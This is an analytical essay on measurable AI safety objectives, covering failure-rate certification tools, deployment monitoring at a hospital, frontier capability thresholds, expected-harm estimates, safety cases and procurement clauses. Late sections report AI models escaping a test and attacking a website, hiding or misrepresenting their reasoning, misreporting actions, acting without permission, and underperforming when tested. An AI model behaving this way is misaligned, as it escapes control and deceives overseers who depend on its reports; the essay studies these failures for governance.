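1. A public authority fixes the acceptable failure rate, along with a domain ε, the range of variation in phrasing, formatting or sensor noise within which the system must stay reliable. They compare this to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die on the roads.
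2. The developer or an outside assessor uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system gets its certificate only if the bound is no higher than the rate the authority fixed.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the first tool for networks that classify images. It works on one image at a time:

1. Make, say, 1,000 copies of the image and alter each one at random, changing no value by more than ε.
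2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate how often a wrong label would get more than a set confidence, such as 60%.

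In one of their examples, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% cut-off is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The image therefore gets a robustness score of about 96%. RoMA needs the network's confidence in each label but no access to its internals. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, it can use near misses to estimate how often failures occur, so it needs far fewer samples than counting failures would.

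gRoMA extends this from a single image to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA on 100 images from each of ten categories and averaged the scores. They then used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance of overestimating the average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of images. Aeroplanes scored highest, at 99.91%, but the error margin was 5 percentage points. At that margin, the test can rule out failure rates above roughly 5%.

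gRoMA also skips images that the network gets wrong before anyone alters them. The network in this trial was 93.7% accurate, so it misread about 6 in 100 ordinary test images, and none of those errors lowers the score. At the hospital, the tool would skip every urgent message that the assistant already misses and then measure how reliably it handles variations of the rest. That is worth knowing, but it isn't the miss rate.

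#### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with a car's automatic emergency brake. The acceptable failure rate is aviation's one in a billion per hour. They divide it among three kinds of disturbance, which are glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The total is

P ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ)

where ωᵢ is how often the car meets disturbance i. With invented numbers, if glare affects 1% of driving hours and causes 4 failures per 100 million of those hours, it uses up 0.4 of the one-in-a-billion budget. The assessor would then run gRoMA on images of pedestrians under each disturbance and certify the brake if the total stayed within the budget.

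Levy and Perl do not report how many images they used in the example or what failure rate they found. They still write that it shows the method holding up "under industrially realistic conditions", though they leave a test on a real system to future work. The example also mixes units, since the budget is per hour and RoMA gives a probability per altered image. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and the car may brake correctly even if the network misreads one of them. To compare the two figures, someone has to work out how errors on single images combine to cause a failure to brake.

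The number of samples required is also a problem. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many are needed to test for a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't do the calculation. If the scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. A plain zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion cases, which is also impractical but far less so. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative.

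The paper also uses δ for two quantities that could be confused in a contract, so a contract based on this framework needs a separate symbol for each. In the explanation of RoMA, δ is the confidence above which a wrong label counts as a failure, such as 60%. In the explanation of the authority's task, δ is the acceptable failure rate, such as one in a billion. Anyone who entered one in a billion as RoMA's confidence threshold would count almost every altered image as a failure. Anyone who used 60% as the acceptable failure rate would accept a system that fails 60% of the time.

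#### Whether the scores are normal

RoMA's calculation is valid only if the scores follow a normal distribution. In the original image experiments, fewer than 13% of images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After the transformation, RoMA gave a result for 82–90% of images, depending on the experiment.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, applied RoMA to two versions of a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. RoMA's robustness estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by testing every possible typing error.

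Levy and Perl offer two options when the scores aren't normally distributed. The assessor can test every possible variation, which is rarely feasible, or redefine the domain until the scores become normal, for example by testing similar words instead of typing errors. Redefining the domain might produce a valid certificate that doesn't cover the typing errors patients will still make.

Scores that pass the normality test may still not be normal far from the mean, where the failure rate is estimated. The most extreme of 1,000 samples is usually a little over 3 standard deviations from the mean, but a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to 6, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, a test on 1,000 samples will often fail to distinguish a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom from a normal one, even though the t distribution has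 about 400 times as many values beyond 6 standard deviations.

#### What accuracy to within 1% proves

Levy and Perl support their claim that RoMA is accurate by citing a comparison in which its results were within 1% of the exact answer. In that comparison, Levy and colleagues ran RoMA alongside Exact Count, an algorithm that calculates exactly how much of the range of possible inputs leads to failure. Exact Count finished within 24 hours for six small artificial networks, but not for any of the networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so RoMA's accuracy on those is unknown.

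The six networks failed on between about 11% and 95% of inputs. Agreement to within 1 percentage point is good at such rates, but a point is 10 in 1,000, which is ten times the hospital's limit and ten million times aviation's. For the most reliable of the six, the exact failure rate was 10.60% and RoMA's estimate was 9.64%, which is too low by about a tenth. The comparison therefore can't support claims about very rare failures. That would require testing RoMA on networks with known failure rates of, say, 1 in 100,000.

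RoMA also excludes deliberate attacks, because it models random disturbances such as a scratched lens. That limit is reasonable for a brake or the hospital's assistant, but not for a chatbot that people try to misuse. Levy and Perl also admit that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly, and that the method suits text less well than images.

None of this is an argument against having a public authority fix the failure rate and the domain before testing begins. The hospital could keep that stage and use the zero-failure test for the testing stage. The zero-failure test assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, and the hospital can collect the 2,995 messages it needs.

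### After release

Once the assistant is in service, the hospital has to look for its misses, because few will be reported. If the assistant marks an urgent message as routine and the patient recovers or goes straight to an emergency department, probably nobody will report it. Reading a random sample of the routine messages would also find few misses. At the limit, the assistant marks about 1 urgent message a month as routine, along with about 49,000 others. Clinicians who read 1,000 of those messages every month would find a miss about once every four years.

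They should therefore also read the messages where misses are likely, such as every message marked routine from a patient who reached an emergency department within two days. The random sample is still necessary because it is the only check on kinds of miss that nobody thought to look for. But each miss in the sample represents about 49 misses, so the hospital should treat a single miss as a reason to read more messages rather than as proof of a breach.

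The assistant's miss rate can also change while the software stays the same, for example when a new illness spreads or younger patients use new slang. If the assistant suddenly starts missing 5 in 1,000, it can take more than two months to reach the yearly limit of 12 misses, at which staff take over the sorting again. An extra alarm at 3 misses in one month would catch such a jump in its first month 88% of the time, if the hospital finds the misses. An assistant whose miss rate is half the limit would set off this alarm by chance in about 1.4% of months.

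Near misses could give an earlier warning. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during live use and forecasting how much longer the system can run at low risk. The hospital could do something similar if the vendor shares the model's probabilities. If the model starts giving more probability to "routine" on messages it correctly marks as urgent, the hospital has reason to investigate before anyone is harmed.

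The comparison with people also needs updating, because human performance changes. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American traffic death rate per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Similarly, an assistant that does better than staff in 2026 could do worse than the staff of 2030.

Checking the figures repeatedly makes a misleading result more likely. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a year of checks has a 46% chance of at least one. Similarly, an assistant exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test on one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if the vendor may try ten times with new messages.

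Some tests stay valid no matter how often the hospital checks the results. Suppose it starts with an imaginary £1. Each urgent message that a nurse opens in time multiplies the balance by 1.0005, and each miss multiplies it by 0.5005. If the assistant's true miss rate is 1 in 1,000 or more, the balance doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check after every message and declare a pass if the balance reaches £20. This test takes longer. A run with no misses needs about 6,000 messages instead of 2,995, and each miss adds about 1,385.

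Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the same kind of multiplication to decide when to stop testing. They focus on the chance that the next task reveals a kind of failure the developer has never seen. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this chance divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 3,000 tests have revealed six kinds of failure and three of them appeared only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 3 in 3,000.

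Li and colleagues replace that estimate with an upper bound that remains valid throughout testing, so a developer can keep testing until the bound is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their bound was tighter than one based on Good–Turing. They also extended the method to automatic graders that make mistakes and to test tasks that differ from live ones. Failures may still be common when the bound is low, since the kinds already seen may keep occurring until the developer fixes them.

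A test result applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. Levy and Perl require a new certificate after any material update or change of domain. At the hospital, "material" should cover changes to the model, its instructions, the backstop and the software that passes messages along. Rerunning the past messages takes little work because the clinicians have already decided which were urgent.

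But if the vendor adjusted the new version after seeing which test messages the old one missed, as it may have, a clean run is much weaker evidence. The hospital should keep some messages that the vendor never sees, and add new ones regularly. Live use won't provide enough messages if updates come quickly. When the model's developer releases a version every two months, each one handles only about 2,000 urgent messages before the next replaces it, and a zero-failure test needs about 3,000.

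## Capability thresholds for the most advanced models

The hospital can count its late messages because an assistant near the limit misses about one a month. The developer of the underlying model also worries about harms that may never have happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped someone build. If society would tolerate one such attack in 1,000 years, a zero-failure test of that limit would take about 3,000 years. Even one failure during the test would also do too much harm to be an acceptable way to gather data.

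Developers measure a model's abilities, which they can observe before anyone is harmed. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or a block on certain requests. METR introduced policies built on such thresholds in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* now compares twelve companies' policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

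Capability thresholds are weakest as a guide to how much harm a model will cause, because harm also depends on who can use the model. A model that can break into company networks may cause enormous damage if anyone can download it, but almost none if only ten of the developer's engineers can use it.

### Three companies' thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. They come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2, April 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). Anthropic's cyber entry reflects a change in version 3.0 of its policy.

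| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
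| Biological | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons. Upper: significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
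| Automated AI research | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic used to list cyber attacks as a risk for which it had yet to define a threshold, but it dropped the category in version 3.0 without defining one. It still tests its models' cyber abilities, but it is not obliged to act on the results.

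An outsider can't fully check any of these thresholds. OpenAI's High level for cyber comes closest to being checkable, because the UK's AI Security Institute can run a model against a simulated network and publish the result, although OpenAI's wording doesn't specify that test or a pass mark. For automated research, anyone can calculate a rate of progress from public benchmark scores, but only the company knows how much of it came from automation. Google DeepMind's cyber and biological thresholds depend on the word "severe", which their wording doesn't quantify.

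The biological thresholds are the hardest to check, even for the companies. Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower threshold. It also wrote that, on a literal reading of its upper threshold, Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help. It still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because the literal wording doesn't match the risk it has in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both declared lower thresholds crossed as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology while saying it had no definitive evidence. This is sensible, but the label then reflects the developer's caution as well as the model's ability.

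### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies in full against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the policy, reasons and a suggested improvement.

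Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a good deal without new science. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis, even the best practices would score only 39%.

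Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. As a result, outsiders often can't tell what a company has promised well enough to check whether it kept that promise.

The percentages depend on a standard that Siméon Campos, one of the team, had proposed with others earlier that year, and applying it takes judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies' written commitments, so a company with careful engineers but a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic's 34% is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

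### Commitment 4 of the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its Commitment 4 deals with acceptable risk. A signatory has to work through it in order:

1. Define tiers for each serious risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though they may also use its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
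2. Explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method.
3. Make the decision with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and for safeguards that people get around.
4. Continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, the developer has to withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

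Developers must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria where tiers don't fit. A signatory with no cyber threshold in its main policy would therefore need to define cyber tiers in another document. OpenAI's separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models it has released and, for risks from models evading oversight, some that it uses only internally. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

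The requirement to define a tier the model hasn't reached is useful because it makes the developer decide how it will respond to the next level of ability before a model gets there. Without this requirement, a company with only one threshold has no further threshold to prompt action once a model crosses the first.

The developer chooses the tiers. They must be measurable, which requires a test, but two developers can comply with very different pass marks. The duty to justify the method at least responds to an earlier criticism. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that companies set specific numbers without rigorous justification, and that little held a developer to account if it wrongly classed a dangerous model as safe.

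### A common threshold from expected harm

To compare rules as different as those in the table, Anterola and colleagues translate them into a common unit. They want a minimum that every company accepts and outsiders can audit, while any company remains free to be stricter. They treat cyber and biological misuse in terms of expected harm, worked out separately for each route an attacker could take:

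expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The difference AI makes is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all routes to harm. This total is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access.

#### Cyber attacks

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The team divided this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful. At $4 million per successful attack, the total is $100 billion. They then assumed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these would succeed.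 That would mean 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion more harm a year.

The next table groups the ten kinds by attacker.

| Attack | Harm without AI | Extra harm if the public can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
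| Attacks on hardened organisations and their suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | Under $0.1 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The release factor depends on whether an attacker can get access, how much of the model's ability survives the safeguards, how many attempts the access allows, how often monitoring fails, and how much leaks by other means. It varies by attacker, because a spy posing as a legitimate business is far harder to keep out than a petty fraudster.

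| Release | Factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of total annual damage with $1 billion, the level that counts as a catastrophe in California's law on advanced AI. To bring the total below that level, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's threshold applies to a single incident and their total covers a year of mostly small ones.

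They chose nearly all these inputs themselves and call them illustrative. Their one firm claim is that the extra harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, since it is still $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs only $100 billion. However, that check varies only the cost of cybercrime. The result also depends on how many extra attempts AI causes, which nobody has measured. The assumed increase, 20% for phishing, is a guess, though it would have to be about 68 times too high for the extra harm to fall below $1 billion.

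The model also leaves out defence, although AI can help companies filter phishing and repair flaws. This would help most against phishing, fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms, which make up 73% of the extra harm. If defenders offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, from attacks on large firms. This figure is also uncertain, because the calculation uses a 60% chance that an attack succeeds, while multiplying the success rates of the separate steps gives 8.4%. Using 8.4% reduces the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

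The team based its proposed threshold on a test instead of the dollar figures. The AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the whole attack at all, using at most 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
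|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Under this rule, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have triggered safeguards in April. In practice, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy required no safeguards for cyber, though the company may have taken precautions anyway.

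Outsiders can run the test, and "any complete attack" is easier to agree on than a particular percentage. The rule has to include the token budget because models get further with more tokens, with no sign yet of levelling off.

The rule has a statistical flaw, though. It requires the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from crossing the threshold. But with the paper's method, that bound is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model that truly succeeds in 2% of attempts would cross the threshold 18% of the time in a test of 10 attempts, and 87% of the time in a test of 100. The parties therefore have to fix the number of attempts beforehand, as the paper also recommends.

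The threshold is also inconsistent with the harm calculation. A model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm under that calculation, mainly through phishing and fraud. The team says that the threshold doesn't rest on the dollar figures, and that higher thresholds should follow for finding flaws and for attacks on hardened targets. But if the figures are right, a threshold for phishing should come first.

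#### Biological weapons

For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a defensible number yet. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. An attacker with several routes through a stage needs only one to work, so two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

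AI has helped most with planning, where models now answer nearly all the standard questions correctly. Physical work and hands-on skill are still the main obstacles to acquiring, preparing and delivering an agent. The overall chance of a successful attack stays low as long as one stage is very unlikely to succeed. But the chances at each stage multiply, so a fivefold improvement at one stage makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed. Laboratory automation and better design software could also weaken the physical obstacles.

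There is little evidence about complete attacks. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans produced by teams with a language model and plans produced by teams with only the internet. Anthropic has run trials in which experts work on a protocol with or without a model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5. These figures don't establish a trend, because the samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test.

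For cyberattacks, researchers can correct a wrong estimate against records of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to guess the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm. The team instead offers a specification for a future threshold, which would apply when experts' estimates, combined with their uncertainty, show that a model makes success much more likely at the three physical stages.

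#### Automated research

The third risk is that AI speeds up the development of AI until safety work can't keep pace. No particular route to harm is easy to calculate, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress and look for the loosest rule that all three companies already accept. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal rate, which adds one extra year of progress over a year. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also adds one extra year (4 × ¼). Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either threshold.

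They therefore propose that a company has crossed the threshold if its models improve at least five times faster than the past trend over at least three months:

(C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ 5r₀, with t₂ − t₁ of at least three months

C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier and a later model, t₁ and t₂ are their release dates, and r₀ is the trend. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

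Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145. This rate of 43.6 points a year is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, which was estimated from just two Claude models, but it is still below the threshold. A company would need to gain about 20 points in three months to cross it.

This is the most usable of the three results, since anyone can repeat the calculation with Epoch's public scores. It is also very permissive. A company that progressed at three times the trend for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, without ever reaching five times the trend. The index also can't show whether the acceleration came from AI or from buying more computers, although Anterola and colleagues argue that a sudden acceleration deserves attention whatever its cause.

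### Safety cases

Where nobody can measure a rate, a developer can still explain why it believes a model is safe enough and let others challenge its reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

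Stelling and colleagues describe three claims, and a safety case for an advanced model typically relies on one or more of them: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Capability thresholds mainly support the first claim. Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to rely on the other two.

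A developer who wants to argue that a model in training won't attack anyone outside the company could divide the argument into smaller claims: the training computers have no route to the internet, a monitor notices attempts to escape, and staff stop the run when it does. Each claim can be tested separately. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted escape attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. These tests don't give a failure rate for the overall argument, because a model may try something that nobody planted. Two safeguards also give much less protection if the same trick defeats both.

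On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) could continue. The proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

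*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team writes the case, and a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it, writes a dissent and estimates the risk separately. The team must reply to the dissent. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

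Several parts of this would work as clauses in a measurable objective. For example, an auditor can check a log to see whether an alert went unanswered past the time limit. However, the developer's own staff still judge whether the case as a whole is convincing. The guidelines also cover only training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they don't apply to the release of a model.

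A safety case is also limited by the quality of its evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Monitoring could also become less reliable. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or writing explanations that mislead the people checking it. The Axios report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, a safety case that depends on reading a model's reasoning is weaker than it looks.

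By November, OpenAI's process included safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before each new stage.

### What thresholds did in 2026

The clearest test of a capability threshold so far is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability" and required its strictest security for all work on them. Many training and testing jobs stopped until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned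 run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

OpenAI would probably have tightened its security under any policy after July, when its own agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But the threshold gave the company a reason to act before it was sure how capable Astra was.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, as *Path to Astra* explains, and began releasing it two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Critical, the highest rating in the framework, therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. The restriction resembles the one in the harm calculation, where giving access only to vetted customers instead of the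 public cuts the harm about 200-fold. An auditor would have to measure whether OpenAI's vetting achieves anything close to that reduction.

Later the same month, OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons unrelated to any capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

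These are failures of behaviour, and a threshold on ability wouldn't have caught them. They are also much easier to count than biological attacks. A developer can give a model 10,000 tasks and record how often it exceeds its permission, just as the hospital counts late messages, so the developer and its customers could agree on an acceptable rate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. That may well be true, and it suggests that commercial and safety reasons favoured the same decision. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when they conflict.

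Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. On that view, if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world faces much the same danger without the careful company's influence.

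The argument has some force, and other companies accept a version of it. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although AiNews notes that OpenAI promises rigorous checks first. The objection is that each company's exception depends on what the others do. Stelling and colleagues warned before the change that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Anterola and colleagues add that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others face pressure to match it. A company's promise to pause only when it is well ahead is also hard to verify, because outsiders don't know the size of its lead.

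After dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that this had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. But competitors and regulators can't rely on a company to repeat a voluntary delay.

InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a set level, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. The first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman don't specify who would enforce the standards.

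OpenAI favours using perplexity, combined with other tests, to set the levels. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. The figure depends on which text the tester uses and how the model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are difficult to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but nobody outside the company can verify them because it calculated them with internal code.

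## Writing safety objectives into contracts

Customers cannot enforce the thresholds a developer sets for itself. The hospital can enforce its contract with the vendor, but only the terms written into it. Those terms apply in a rough order, and a gap in the early ones can make the later ones useless.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, tried to write such terms on a large scale in its clause 552.239-7001, which covers large language models that agencies buy. GSA published a first draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final text on 28 September, effective 19 October. The clause mainly concerns protecting government data, but it also deals with accuracy, testing and model updates.

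### From definitions to remedies

The hospital starts the contract with definitions, attaching its scoring rule and operating domain and giving both priority over the vendor's standard terms. Software terms often disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, so without a priority rule they could cancel the limit of 1 in 1,000. GSA's final text overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

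GSA leaves some of its own terms undefined, though. For example, it may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she doesn't know exactly what that means. A vendor that doesn't know either can't check its model for such content before delivery.

The next step is an acceptance test on messages the vendor has not seen. Without one, the hospital will probably judge the assistant by a demonstration on messages the vendor chose, and simply using the assistant may count as accepting it. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed the government to run its own benchmarks at any time without having to give the contractor access to the data or methods.

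Secret questions stop a vendor from tuning its system to the test, but a vendor that fails under a secret scoring rule can't tell whether the test was at fault. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that, in the June revision, GSA agreed to disclose enough for a contractor to understand an adverse finding and fix the problem. The hospital can mostly avoid this difficulty by sharing the scoring rule and keeping only the test messages secret.

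Passing a test in January gives the hospital no claim over poor performance in March unless the vendor also warrants later performance. GSA's final text requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it prioritises accuracy. The contractor therefore promises only to take care, as the French doctor does. A contractor that buys the model from another company can configure it but usually can't train it.

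The warranty is of little use if nobody measures the service afterwards, so the contract also needs to set a continuing service level and name who will check it. At the hospital, this checking takes about 17 hours a month in total for three clinicians who each read 1,000 routine messages. If the contract doesn't assign that work, probably nobody will do it, and most misses will go unnoticed.

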